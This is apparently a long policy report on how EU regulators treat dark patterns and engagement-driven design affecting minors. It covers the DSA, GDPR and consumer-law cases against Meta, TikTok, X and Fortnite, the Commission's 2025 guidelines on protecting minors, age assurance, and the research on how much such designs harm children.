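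According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*, the Commission objected to dark patterns in Meta's process for reporting illegal content, namely unnecessary steps and deceptive design that could be "confusing and dissuading". It thought Meta's system for flagging and removing such content, including child sexual abuse material, might be ineffective as a result. Meta denied any breach.

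This case is easier than a general complaint about manipulation. The DSA already requires a reporting tool to be accessible and user-friendly, so the Commission could count the steps and check whether the tool met that standard. The exception in Article 25(2) is also less of a problem, because reporting a post is hard to describe as a commercial decision.

The findings were never tested, because the case ended in November 2026 when Meta committed to a two-click route. The case shows what the Commission regards as a dark pattern and what remedy it will accept, but a court would not treat it as a ruling that the old process was unlawful.

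### TikTok's privacy pop-ups

The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises TikTok under the GDPR, opened its inquiry on its own initiative. Its *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* (2023) examined the company's compliance with several GDPR articles and incorporated a binding decision by the European Data Protection Board, which issues such decisions when national regulators cannot agree on a cross-border case. The case covered TikTok's handling of data between 31 July and 31 December 2020, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok ordered to eliminate unfair design practices concerning children after EDPB binding*. The DSA did not yet exist, so the case did not test the boundary between the two laws.

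New TikTok accounts were public by default, including those of children. A pop-up offered users aged 13 to 17 a choice of "Go Private" or "Skip" when they registered. The "Skip" button was on the right, and a child who pressed it kept a public account. The European Federation of Data Protection Officers' *Following EDPB Decision, TikTok ordered to eliminate unfair design practices concerning children* reports the European Data Protection Board's view that this had a "cascading effect" on the child's privacy elsewhere on the platform.

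Another pop-up appeared when a child was about to post a video. Its "Post Now" option was in bold, darker text, which made the route to the privacy settings less obvious, according to Deceptive Patterns' *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited*.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) found that neither pop-up presented the options in an objective and neutral way. It based this finding on the GDPR's principle that companies must process personal data fairly. That test is much easier for a regulator to meet than the one in Article 25 of the DSA, because nothing on either screen was false and users could make their accounts private with one tap. The preset public profile was therefore easier to challenge under data protection law.

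TikTok had to remove the designs and pay €345 million, according to Truță's *TikTok Fined €345 Million over 'Nudging' Kids to Opt for Public, Post-Now* (2023). The fine covered all the regulator's findings on children's data, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for two badly designed pop-ups alone.

### Fortnite's item shop

Fortnite is free to play, but Epic Games sells costumes and other cosmetic items in an in-game shop. In 2024 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) found three breaches in the shop. According to CMS's *ACM fines Epic Games after ruling Fortnite encouraged children to buy*, the legal basis was the Dutch law on unfair commercial practices. The breaches correspond to the three levels of the UCPD.

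- **"Buy now" and "Get it now".** Advertising that directly urges children to buy is illegal in all circumstances. ACM did not have to show that the words affected anyone, and it fined Epic €562,500.
- **False countdowns.** Some items stayed on sale after their timers reached zero. ACM found these timers misleading because they exploited children's fear of missing out, and imposed another €562,500.
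- **Unpredictable countdowns.** Other items sometimes disappeared at zero and sometimes did not, so a child had 24 hours to make sense of an offer that was impossible to understand. ACM held that this fell short of professional diligence.

ACM used the term "dark pattern" for the unpredictable countdowns, although the false ones fit the term's usual meaning at least as well. It responded to them with a binding instruction to change the shop and imposed the two fines for the other breaches.

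The fines were small for a company of Epic's size, but Epic removed the countdown timers worldwide and began showing the date each item would leave the shop. Dutch players under 18 now see only items that remain available for at least 48 hours. ACM checked in July 2024 and found that Epic was complying.

Epic appealed but did not dispute the finding on misleading timers or the size of the fines. ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam* reports that the court rejected the appeal on all points on 14 January 2026. Epic could still take the case to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such matters.

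The Rotterdam judgment in the Fortnite case matters most for the question of whose reaction counts. The court held that ACM was right to assess the shop from the perspective of children under 18. ACM had found that the game was aimed at children and appealed to them, and the UCPD allows a narrower benchmark in that situation. In the X decision, the Commission wrote about users in general and singled out only older people and those with weaker digital skills, who seemed modestly more likely to misunderstand the checkmark. A regulator that wanted to judge a general social network by its effect on 13-year-olds would find more support in the Rotterdam judgment than in the X decision.

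### What counted as proof

The Commission did not test the checkmark on users, and X made this a large part of its defence. X argued that the right benchmark was an average user who is reasonably critical and careful, and that the Commission had never examined whether such a user was likely to be deceived. The Commission replied that requiring consumer tests in every case would be disproportionate when the breach is straightforward. It borrowed the UCPD principle that the average consumer test is not statistical and that authorities can use their own judgement about how people typically react. It considered publicly available information enough to show that calling unverified accounts "verified" is deceptive.

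The Commission also had evidence from a 2023 survey by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues, in which more than half of the respondents wrongly thought the badge still required proof of identity. X objected that the sample was small and American, and that the survey was done soon after the change and before the DSA applied to the platform. These are reasonable objections to using the survey to measure what Europeans believed in 2025, but the Commission needed it only to support a conclusion it had already drawn from the interface.

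More damaging evidence came from inside Twitter, where employees had written a long document before the launch warning that the new badge could confuse users and help impostors. A former employee confirmed the document's contents in an interview with the Commission. X's own risk assessment acknowledged that some users might wrongly think the company had verified subscribers' identities. Yet X told the Commission that it had done no research or A/B testing on how people understood the badge. This evidence bears more on whether X was at fault, which the Commission must show before it can fine the company, than on whether the design was deceptive.

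Some evidence suggested that users had been informed about the badge. Early in the investigation, the German coordinator told the Commission that X's help pages explained the badge transparently and that press coverage should have made people aware of the change. The Commission answered that the help pages were too far from where people saw the badge, and that the coverage was mostly in English and did not help new users. In 2025 X also showed a banner about the badge in all the languages of the European Economic Area, which it said received more than 90 million impressions. The Commission was not persuaded, because users saw the banner only once but continued to see the misleading label every day.

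Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that outside researchers could in principle have reached most of the same results without confidential information. Outsiders could also have gathered much of the evidence in the other cases. Anyone could see Meta's feed reset by closing and reopening the app, and Meta gave the Amsterdam court no technical justification for the reset. ACM could compare Fortnite's timers with what remained on sale afterwards. The Board criticised the labels and layout of two TikTok screens.

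Fabbri expects that harder cases, such as one about the addictive features of TikTok's feed, may need investigative tools that the Commission did not use against X. To show that a streak breaches Article 25, for example, a regulator would probably need evidence of how it changes children's behaviour, and much of that evidence is in the company's data.

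## What must platforms do to protect minors?

A platform can breach Article 28 of the DSA, which protects minors, even if its design does not interfere with a minor's decisions. For example, a streak feature can breach it without deceiving users, and so can a public profile that a minor could make private with one tap. Under Articles 34 and 35, the largest services must also look for risks to minors and reduce them.

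### The four paragraphs of Article 28

The Digital Services Act's main duty to minors requires providers of online platforms accessible to them to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security (Council of the EU, 2022). Because the duty concerns the platform's measures, an authority can find a breach without showing that a child was harmed, and harm to one child does not prove a breach.

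Paragraph 2 bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. An app can still show a 14-year-old an advert for football boots because the child is watching a football video, but not because the child watched football clips last week. The ban applies even if the child or a parent consents. It covers only advertising, so it does not stop the platform from using the same profile to pick the next video.

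Article 28(3) does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data to work out whether a user is a minor. According to Recital 71, the ban on profiled advertising should not give platforms a reason to collect everyone's age. One drawback is that a platform with little information about its users' ages has less to do under Article 28(2). The rule also fits poorly with the age checks the Commission now expects from some services.

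Paragraph 4 lets the Commission issue guidelines on the main duty after consulting the European Board for Digital Services. The Commission issued them in July 2025.

### Why "adults only" does not settle the matter

Recital 71 treats a platform as accessible to minors if its terms allow them to use it, if it is aimed at minors or mostly used by them, or if the provider is otherwise aware that some of its users are minors. A social network with a minimum age of 13 is clearly covered, but the provider of a pornography site whose terms exclude anyone under 18 might argue that its site isn't.

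Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), a provider whose terms bar minors is still subject to Article 28 unless it takes effective measures to keep them out. If a line in the terms were enough, the sites with the most harmful content would have the most to gain from adding one.

The Commission also takes a broad view of when a provider should know that minors use its service. The signs include dates of birth from registration, promotion to minors, a known appeal to them, similarity to services they already use, and research that finds them among the users. The research can be independent, so a provider can be expected to know about minors even if it has never looked for them itself.

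This is the Commission's interpretation, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative one. The Commission has nevertheless opened proceedings against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos over risks to minors, including the lack of effective age verification, and the investigations were still under way when it replied to the European Parliament (European Commission, 2026).

Small firms are exempt from Article 28. However, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's law on broadcasting and video services, still requires small video-sharing platforms to operate age verification for content that may harm minors' development.

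### How binding the guidelines are

The guidelines constrain the Commission even though they are not law. By adopting them, it declared that it would apply them to the cases they describe and so "impose a limit on the exercise of its discretion". It would have to justify departing from its own text if it wanted to penalise a platform for doing something the guidelines recommend. However, following the guidelines in full does not guarantee compliance with Article 28, and a platform that ignores a recommendation may still comply by other suitable means.

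The guidelines give national coordinators more freedom than the Commission, since coordinators "may also draw inspiration" from them. A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms* describes the guidelines more strictly, as a benchmark against which both the Commission and the coordinators will assess platforms.

Companies can reasonably complain that this leaves them unsure how to comply. The law requires a "high level" of safety but does not define that level, the guidelines offer no safe harbour, and a company that misjudges the standard can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A cautious firm might respond by removing useful features or excluding minors altogether.

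Supporters of a broad obligation usually argue that one fixed list would not suit both a pornography site and a homework forum, and that companies know their own services better than legislators do. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) presents the guidelines as a way to make that obligation more concrete. They partly succeed. A developer could program the recommended default settings directly from the text, but it would be much harder to program a limit on "excessive" volumes of commercial content, or to decide when tracking a child's viewing time is in the child's best interests. On those points the complaint about vagueness is fair, and it will remain so until there are more decisions and judgments. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would replace some of this guidance with binding rules.

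The Commission promised to review the guidelines within 12 months. That period has passed, whether counted from their adoption in July 2025 or their publication in the Official Journal that October. It is unclear what the review concluded, and no amended version appears to have replaced the original, which Galissaire still treated as current in late September 2026. The delay matters in practice because the guidelines let some adult services use age estimation as a temporary substitute for age verification, in principle only until the first review.

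### The risk review

Under the guidelines, a platform should first assess how likely minors are to use its service and what risks they would face there. The European Commission 5Cs classification groups these into content, conduct, contact, consumer and cross-cutting risks. The platform should rate the level of risk, for example as low, medium or high, list its existing protections and decide what else it needs. It should also choose metrics to track whether the measures work, and consider the measures' side effects on children's rights, such as access to information.

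Platforms should repeat the review at least once a year and whenever they make a significant change, such as altering the recommender system or adding generative AI tools. They should involve children in the review, give it to the supervisory authorities and publish its outcomes.

The most demanding standard applies when evidence is uncertain. If there is a reasonable indication that a feature poses risks to children, the platform should prevent or reduce those risks "until there is evidence that its effects are not harmful to children". A platform therefore can't leave a suspect feature unchanged just because researchers disagree about it. Taken literally, the standard is nearly impossible to meet, because studies can rarely show that a feature harms no child. The requirement that measures be proportionate should prevent the most extreme results.

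### What should be off by default

Most users leave default settings alone, so the Commission wants minors' accounts to start with the strongest protection. At a minimum, the following should be off:

- visibility of the child's posts and account information to anyone the child has not accepted;
- messages, comments, tags and likes from accounts the child has not accepted;
- location, microphone, camera and photo access, and contact syncing;
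- autoplay and the hosting of live streams;
- push notifications, which should also stay off during core sleep hours whatever the child chooses;
- like counts, streaks, read receipts and the "is typing" signal;
- suggestions of other accounts to follow;
- filters associated with harm to body image or self-esteem.

Making profiles public by default therefore clearly departs from the guidelines, though it is a weak case under Article 25. In July 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of leaving children's accounts open to adults, according to Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026). The accusation has not led to a fine.

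A child can change many of these settings, but the platform should not encourage it. It should present the options neutrally, warn of the consequences and offer an easy way to undo changes, such as a one-click reset. If a child turns on location sharing, it should turn off again after the session. Some protections should apply regardless of the settings. For instance, strangers should never be able to find or contact a minor easily, and the platform should never suggest a minor's account to adults.

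### Features that keep children on the app

The guidelines also advise platforms not to expose minors to persuasive design "aimed predominantly at engagement" that may lead to overuse or compulsive habits. Examples include infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications timed to regain a child's attention, virtual rewards for repeated actions, and unnecessary gestures, such as pulling down the screen to load new posts that the app could have displayed without it.

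The list also includes signs of scarcity or urgency. Consumer law bans countdowns that misstate when an offer ends, but this recommendation is not limited to false claims, so it could also cover accurate countdowns.

The word "predominantly" is open to interpretation. Recital 67 covers dark patterns that distort choice "on purpose or in effect", whereas this passage seems to require a judgement about what a feature is for. A company will rarely say that it built a feature mainly to keep children scrolling. Internal targets may be better evidence of its purpose, for example if the team measured the feature's success only in minutes of use.

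Platforms should offer time management tools that deter children from staying longer and notify them of how much time they have spent. They should make accounts easy to delete, rather than burying the "delete account" button several menus down. Chatbots built into a platform should not switch on automatically.

### Recommendations and spending

Under the guidelines, platforms that recommend content to minors should give priority to explicit signals, which are preferences users state directly, such as by choosing "football" from a list of topics or pressing "show me less". Platforms should use implicit signals, which come from behaviour such as how long a child watches a video or what the child clicks on, only after assessing whether this is in the child's best interests.

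If a 13-year-old pauses for 40 seconds on a video about extreme dieting, a system that relies on viewing time may treat the pause as interest and recommend similar videos, even if the child was upset by it. Under the guidelines, platforms should prevent repeated exposure to this kind of content. They should also stop using data about what minors do elsewhere online, explain why they recommended each item, and let minors reset their feed completely and permanently. A service that bases its feed mainly on viewing time would need a substantial redesign to do this.

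The Commission's main concern about spending is that children may not understand how much they are paying. For example, a game platform might sell a costume for 800 gems but offer gems only in packs of 500 for €4.99. A child who wants the costume has to buy two packs for €9.98 and is left with 200 gems that are useful only for another purchase. Under the guidelines, minors should not be exposed to virtual currencies that make transactions less transparent in this way, and in-app purchases should be priced in the national currency.

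Platforms should also not expose minors to paid loot boxes (virtual packages with random contents) or to purchases that seem necessary to use a supposedly free service. They should consider asking guardians to approve payments, and perhaps should prevent some age groups from buying anything. Tools for guardians can only supplement other protections, because some parents are absent or disengaged and platforms cannot always verify who is giving consent.

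### Age assurance and the dispute over privacy

Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. The European Commission distinguishes three kinds:

| Method | How it works | When the guidelines accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user enters a date of birth or clicks "I am over 18" | Never sufficient to ensure a high level of protection |
| Age estimation | A system judges the user's likely age or age range | Risk-based minimum ages below 18; medium risks that milder measures cannot reduce; temporarily in place of verification |
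| Age verification | An identity document or other verified source establishes age with a high degree of certainty | Pornography, gambling, alcohol and tobacco; services restricted to adults because of identified risks; legal minimum ages; other risks that less intrusive measures cannot reduce as effectively |

Before restricting access by age, a platform should assess whether a milder measure would be enough, and publish the result. Any method it uses to check age should be accurate, reliable, hard to get around, no more intrusive than necessary and non-discriminatory. The guidelines describe a fictional network, SadMedia, that admits users from 13 and estimates age to within two years. It could admit an 11-year-old by mistaking them for 13, or exclude a 14-year-old by mistaking them for 12. The Commission regards this as poor practice. Platforms should offer more than one method and a way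 to challenge mistakes.

One objection to age checks is that a site can't identify children without checking adults too. If everyone has to show an identity card to visit a pornography site, someone may end up with a record linking names to sexual interests. Estimating users' ages is not necessarily less intrusive. The Commission notes that less accurate methods may process more personal data. These concerns came up when the European Data Protection Board consulted on how the DSA and the GDPR interact. Non-governmental organisations wanted stricter data protection standards and clear limits on surveillance technologies, while businesses concentrated on how to apply the rules in practice, including those on age assurance (EDPB, 2026).

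The Commission's approach separates proof of age from proof of identity. A trusted third party checks the user's age once and issues a digital token to the user's phone. When the user visits an adult site, the phone proves that the user is over 18 without revealing their name or exact age. The issuer does not learn which site they visited. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else, can support such a system.

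This answers the strongest form of the privacy worry well, provided that platforms use systems that work this way. The technology was still developing in early 2026. Slides from a January event held by Stiftung Datenschutz (2026), a German data protection foundation, describe two completed releases of the Commission's age verification app, with zero-knowledge proofs planned for the next one. Five member states were front runners. The app is designed mainly to prove that a user is over 18. It can handle lower ages only in countries that support proof of them, so it is better suited to keeping children off pornography sites than to telling a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old on a social network.

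The EDPB accepted in the final text of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (September 2026) that Article 28 can provide a legal basis for processing personal data. The platform must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. It should avoid checks that allow unambiguous identification of users, and should not permanently store a person's age or age range on the basis of Article 28 alone.

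The last condition could cause practical problems. The Commission wants platforms to check age at registration where possible and use the result to give each child a suitable experience. But a platform that cannot store even an age range would struggle to track which accounts need the protective settings. It may need another legal basis for storing that information, or it could give everyone the same settings, which the Commission encourages anyway.

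Under Article 28(3), platforms do not have to process extra data to find out who is a minor in order to comply with Article 28. A pornography site could argue that it therefore has no duty to check ages. The guidelines cite Article 28(3) as a reason to process as little data as possible, which does not fully answer this argument. Such a site also cannot solve the problem by making its service safe for all ages. The Commission has a stronger case against very large sites, because Article 35 expressly mentions age verification and Article 28(3) limits only the obligations in Article 28.

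### The extra duties of very large services

Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, functioning and use. These include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on the rights of the child, the protection of minors and public health, as well as serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. Services must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. They must carry out an assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

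The DSA mentions addiction only in two recitals, not in its articles. Recital 81 refers to interfaces that "intentionally or unintentionally exploit the weaknesses and inexperience of minors" or that may cause addictive behaviour. Recital 83 covers interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Neither requires the company to have intended the effect. Both use the word "may", so a service should assess a feature before anyone has proved that it is addictive.

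Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks found. These can include changing the interface, introducing parental controls or age verification, and testing and adapting the recommender system. The choice should take into account the provider's resources and the effects on fundamental rights, particularly freedom of expression. Under Recital 89, providers should also consider the best interests of minors when choosing measures.

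A company can combine this assessment with its risk review under the Article 28 guidelines. But even if it follows the guidelines, it may need to take further measures to comply with Articles 34 and 35.

### One streak, three sets of rules

Suppose a social network has 60 million monthly users in the EU and is designated as a very large online platform. It awards users a flame for each day they post publicly. At 10 p.m. it reminds a 13-year-old that a 46-day streak will end in two hours. The count is correct, and the flames and reminders were both on when the child joined.

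Articles 25, 28, 34 and 35 do not shift the burden of proof to the company, so the authority must prove any breach. What it must prove differs considerably from one article to another.

The authority must show under Article 25 that the streak or the reminder manipulates the child or otherwise materially impairs a free and informed decision, such as whether to open the app again that evening. If a company test found that 34% of minors returned after 10 p.m. with the reminder and 22% without it, this would show that the reminder works, but many lawful reminders also work. The authority would also need evidence that children felt unable to stop or returned against their own wishes. Even then, the company could argue that consumer law covers the practice and that Article 25 therefore does not apply.

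Under Article 28, the authority can assess whether the platform's protective measures are good enough without examining the child's decision. According to the guidelines, streaks and push notifications should be off by default, and notifications should stay off during core sleep hours, which may well include 10 p.m. for a 13-year-old. Even when a child has turned notifications on, they should concern only direct contacts or accounts and channels that the child follows or engages with, which rules out reminders about the child's own streak.

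The guidelines are not binding, so the authority would still have to show that the platform breached Article 28 itself. In practice, the platform would need to explain why its own approach protects minors equally well, and its risk review should contain the evidence.

Turning a streak off by default might not be enough. The default setting implies that a child may switch it on, but the guidelines also say minors should not be exposed to rewards for repeated actions if the rewards are mainly meant to increase engagement and may lead to overuse. A platform would have a better defence if the streak served another purpose, such as encouraging daily practice in a language-learning community.

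Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission would start with the documents supporting the company's risk assessments, which the company must keep for at least three years and hand over on request. If the company never considered how the streak feature might affect minors' sleep or well-being, that omission could itself support a finding of breach. If it identified a risk and responded with a screen-time tool, the Commission could ask how many minors use the tool and whether they spend less time on the app as a result. The Commission would have to show that the assessment was inadequate or that the response was not reasonable, proportionate and effective, but it would not have to prove that the streak had harmed a particular child.

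If the same network had 20 million users, Articles 34 and 35 would not apply, but the national coordinator could still rely on Article 28. If a company with 30 staff and €5 million in turnover ran the network, Articles 25 and 28 would not apply either, and an authority that objected to the streak would have to use consumer or data protection law.

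## How strongly does manipulative design affect minors?

Manipulative designs are common in apps that children use, and experiments show that some of them strongly influence adults' choices. How much infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications harm minors is much less clear. Many studies link heavy social media use to poor mental health, but that link is weak evidence about the effect of any single feature.

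### How common the designs are

The European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2023) reported the most quoted figure, that 97% of the websites and apps most popular among EU consumers used at least one dark pattern. Mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers, checked the sites and apps. The most common patterns were hidden information, preselected options, nagging, difficult cancellation and forced registration.

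Consumer authorities got a much lower figure when they checked online shops in early 2023. They found dark patterns on 148 of 399 sites (37%) and in 27 of 102 apps, according to the European Commission. The two results are compatible because the authorities looked for only three practices (false countdowns, hidden information and interfaces that steer people towards a purchase or subscription), and a search for more designs would flag more sites. Neither exercise focused on services for children.

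Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence for children in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*. They recorded which apps 160 American children aged 3 to 5 used on their own phones or tablets, and selected up to three of each child's most-used apps. Two trained coders then played each selected app for 10 to 15 minutes.

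Of the 133 apps, 107 had at least one manipulative feature, and the average was three. All but two of the children used at least one such app. In *Kick the Buddy*, a character on the shop page told players, "Don't just stand there, buy something!", which resembles the direct appeals for which the Dutch authority fined Epic. *Todo Math* showed a character with a large tear in its eye while inviting the child to start a free trial. Almost half the apps made it hard to stop playing, for example by moving straight to the next level without offering a pause. Free apps had a median of three manipulative features, compared with one in paid apps.

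These numbers describe the apps the children used, but they don't represent all children's apps. The families were volunteers, and the researchers chose the most-used apps partly because they expected manipulative features to be easier to find there. Their definition of manipulative features is also broader than Article 25's, since it includes rewards for returning the next day. Many of the apps are probably simple games that fall outside the DSA. The study measured only whether the features were present, so it cannot show how the children responded to them.

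### How far they change choices

In the best-known experiments, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered American adults a dubious identity-theft protection plan. About 11% signed up when they could simply accept or decline. About 26% signed up when the design used mild dark patterns, such as an "accept" button marked "recommended" and a guilt-inducing option for refusing, and 42% did when it used aggressive ones, which made people who refused sit through several more screens.

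A second experiment tested techniques separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while "must act now" messages did not increase sales. The evidence of an effect on adults is therefore stronger for obstruction, such as a hard-to-find "delete account" button, than for urgency, such as a countdown clock. Children may be more susceptible to countdown clocks than adults, as the Dutch decision on Fortnite suggests, but an experiment on adults cannot show whether they are.

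A higher sign-up rate does not prove manipulation, because a good advert also increases sales. In *Testing for Manipulation*, funded through the Commission's behavioural study, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues instead measured how much more often people make inconsistent choices with a given design than with a plain one. This is closer to what Article 25 protects than a count of sign-ups. In the published version, dark patterns made inconsistent choices about personal data 6 to 12 percentage points more likely. In a second, market experiment, one of the same designs increased inconsistent choices by 42 points, so the effect depends heavily on the setting. A transparency remedy that the researchers tested did not reduce the effect.

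Young children understand less about persuasion, as Radesky and colleagues point out, which may make them more susceptible to dark patterns than adults. But research on adults gives mixed results on who is most susceptible. Luguri and Strahilevitz found a stronger effect on less educated people, while other experimental work found that all groups are susceptible and that age, income and education make little clear difference. That work also found that dark patterns are less effective when people must take a further step to pay. A 13-year-old without a bank card may be fairly safe from a one-click purchase, but not on a console with a parent's card details saved.

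Companies could answer many of these questions from their own tests. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) notes that private companies hold much of the knowledge from online experiments, and that their interests may conflict with those of their users.

### Do endless feeds cause compulsive use or harm?

A feature can prolong use without making anyone ill, so the two effects need separate evidence. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Brennan Schaffner and colleagues tested whether autoplay prolongs use by switching it off for some of 76 American Netflix users. Daily viewing and average session length both fell significantly. This is good evidence that autoplay keeps people watching, but it does not show that the viewers were worse off, and we may not be able to infer much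 about teenagers on TikTok from a small sample of Netflix users.

The main recent review of harm to minors written for EU policymakers is *Child safety online* (Fegert and Melchior, July 2026), by the co-chairs of the Commission's expert panel on child safety online. They found that much of the evidence on social media and minors' health is correlational and allows no causal conclusions. They described the links between social media and poor sleep, reduced well-being and emotional distress in young adolescents as "generally small" and dependent on context.

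Social anxiety and time online also seem to affect each other. A socially anxious teenager may go online to avoid face-to-face contact, and the time online may then make the anxiety worse. A survey showing that anxious teenagers are online more often cannot separate these two effects.

The evidence on sleep is stronger. Fegert and Melchior report that interventions to reduce screen use before bedtime lengthened sleep and improved alertness the next day. This gives some support to the Commission's advice to keep notifications off at night, although the interventions reduced screen use in general.

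The co-chairs still thought there was enough evidence to act. They recommended restricting access for children under 13 until providers show that their services are safe, and said the burden of proof should fall on companies instead of regulators, parents and children. They also called for randomised trials of individual features, long-term European studies and better access to platforms' data.

These recommendations are in some tension, because if independent researchers can't yet establish what infinite scroll does to children, a company may find it equally hard to prove that the feature is harmless. The best argument for shifting the burden of proof to companies is that they control the data and can run the trials. Patrick Grady of the Chamber of Progress, a critic from the industry, objected to the broad range of services covered. He says in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes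 beyond an age ban* (Schaefer, 2026) that most concern is about specific features on a handful of platforms. His objection is reasonable as a case against a broad age limit, but it makes trials of those features more important.

### The dispute over "addiction"

Some researchers liken problematic social media use to substance addiction. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain*, a 2025 article, describes the usual framework, a cycle of intoxication, withdrawal and preoccupation that involves the brain's reward system. It cites studies in which excessive use correlated with less grey matter in part of that system, and in which giving and receiving "likes" activated it.

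Brain scans are weaker evidence of addiction than they may appear, because enjoyable activities, including many that nobody would call addictive, generally activate the reward system. *Navigating the Algorithm*, a 2026 review, describes a three-year study in which the brains of teenagers who habitually checked social media developed differently from those of teenagers who did not. But it notes that other research on screen use found no effect on how the brain is functionally organised, and that causal pathways have not yet been established.

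The differences may also partly predate the heavy use. In *Longitudinal associations between social media use, mental well-being and structural brain development*, Achterberg, Becht and colleagues (2022) found that adolescents who used social media more than their peers had a thicker cortex in parts of the prefrontal area at the start of the study, followed by stronger thinning in some regions.

Other researchers object that the average effects are too small to justify such alarming language. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Critics, among them the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, reply that such analyses understate the effects that matter by combining social media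 with television and other screens, and girls with boys.

Part of the disagreement is about what "addiction" means. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires impaired control, and gaming that takes priority over other activities and continues despite negative consequences. It has no equivalent diagnosis for social media. A teenager who constantly checks an app because a friend is in hospital is not addicted, but might score as having a symptom on a questionnaire. "Compulsive use" is usually a safer term, and it is sufficient for the law because Articles 28, 34 and 35 do not require an authority to diagnose anyone.

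### What averages and screen time can hide

Suppose 1,000 teenagers start using a new feed. On a 100-point scale, the well-being of 50 of them falls by 10 points, 450 gain one point each, and the rest stay the same. The average falls by 0.05 points, which researchers would probably report as no effect, even though one teenager in 20 is considerably worse off. On a platform with six million minors, the same share would be 300,000 people.

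Fegert and Melchior give reasons to expect differences of this kind. For example, they report particularly strong and persistent negative effects among adolescent girls. Extroverted teenagers with good offline friendships may strengthen them through social media, while introverted teenagers with few friends may be more exposed to unwanted contact. But researchers who examine enough subgroups will eventually find one that appears to be harmed only because of chance variation in the data. A claim about a vulnerable minority is more convincing if the researchers specified the group in advance or found the same result in a second sample.

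The problem with measuring screen time is that it doesn't distinguish between kinds of use. Two 14-year-olds may both spend three hours a day on the same app, one editing videos with friends and the other watching autoplayed clips until 1 a.m., but a study of total hours would treat them as identical. The panel's co-chairs report that passive scrolling may be associated with more depressive symptoms and loneliness, while posting and messaging tend to go with higher well-being, although some results are mixed.

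Even if the second teenager becomes depressed, infinite scroll may not be the cause. The videos themselves, bullying in the comments, lost sleep or an earlier illness could all explain it. People vs Big Tech, a campaign group, argues that autoplay and infinite scroll make it hard to find a natural stopping point. This is plausible, and a platform could test it by giving a random half of its teenage users a "show more" button after every 20 videos and leaving everything else unchanged. It could compare how late the two groups stayed online, how often they used the app longer than they intended, and how well they slept.

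### Where Parliament's figures come from

The European Parliament's *Protection of minors online*, a non-binding resolution of 26 November 2025, is a common source of statistics in this debate. Its footnotes show that several of these statistics support narrower claims than readers might assume.

The claim that one in four children and young people shows "problematic" or "dysfunctional" smartphone use comes from a January 2019 study by Olatz Lopez-Fernandez and Daria Kuss for the European Parliament's research service. A systematic review by Sohn and colleagues, also from 2019 and cited by Bits of Freedom (2026) in its work on addictive design, found a similar rate of about 23%. Both studies are about seven years old, and smartphone use covers far more than social media. For social media, Fegert and Melchior cite a lower figure from the World Health Organization, which found signs of problematic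 use in about one in ten adolescents.

According to the resolution, 78% of 13- to 17-year-olds check their devices at least hourly and 46% do so almost constantly. Its footnote cites a 2023 paper by Maza and colleagues on habitual checking and brain development. A brain study is unlikely to be the original source of these percentages, which probably come from an earlier survey. The figure of more than seven hours a day online comes from the data company Statista and covers people aged 16 to 24, most of whom are adults.

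Parliament took its 97% figure for dark patterns from the Commission's behavioural study and correctly describes it as covering popular websites and apps used by EU consumers. Quoting it as the share of children's services that manipulate their users is a mistake. The resolution also states, without giving a source, that studies have shown excessive social media use can affect minors' brain development. Eight months later, the panel's co-chairs were more cautious and called research on screen exposure and brain development largely correlational.

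### What a regulator needs to prove

The main evidence that a button is deceptive is often visible on the screen, as it was with X's checkmark. If the company disputes that users misunderstand the button, the authority can test it on 13-year-olds. The authority does not have to show that anyone became anxious or lost sleep.

An endless feed may contain nothing false, it differs from one child to the next, and screenshots show little about its effects. Leiser points out that some manipulative systems may respond differently to the same input, with results nobody can fully explain. A case under Articles 34 and 35 therefore needs evidence that connects the design to a foreseeable risk. National averages for screen time are too general for that. Internal experiments, records of late-night use and complaints from children who could not stop would be much better. The Commission's cases against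 TikTok and Meta will test how much of this evidence it can obtain.

The strength of the evidence also affects which remedy is proportionate. A child who likes autoplay can turn it back on with a few taps, so the evidence from adults that it prolongs viewing largely justifies turning it off by default. Removing personalised feeds for every minor would need better evidence of harm, because many minors value them. Regulators should also check whether a remedy works once it is in place. CDT's *The Kids Are Online* (2025), a report on a research symposium about child safety, notes that data on how current interventions affect well-being are limited.

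## What has the Commission done about design that keeps minors online?

By early December 2026 the Commission had closed one case about addictive design, over a TikTok rewards programme, and issued preliminary findings against the main apps of TikTok and Meta. It had not fined either company for addictive design. All three cases rely on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large services to assess and reduce systemic risks. They concern users of all ages, but the Commission regards minors as especially exposed.

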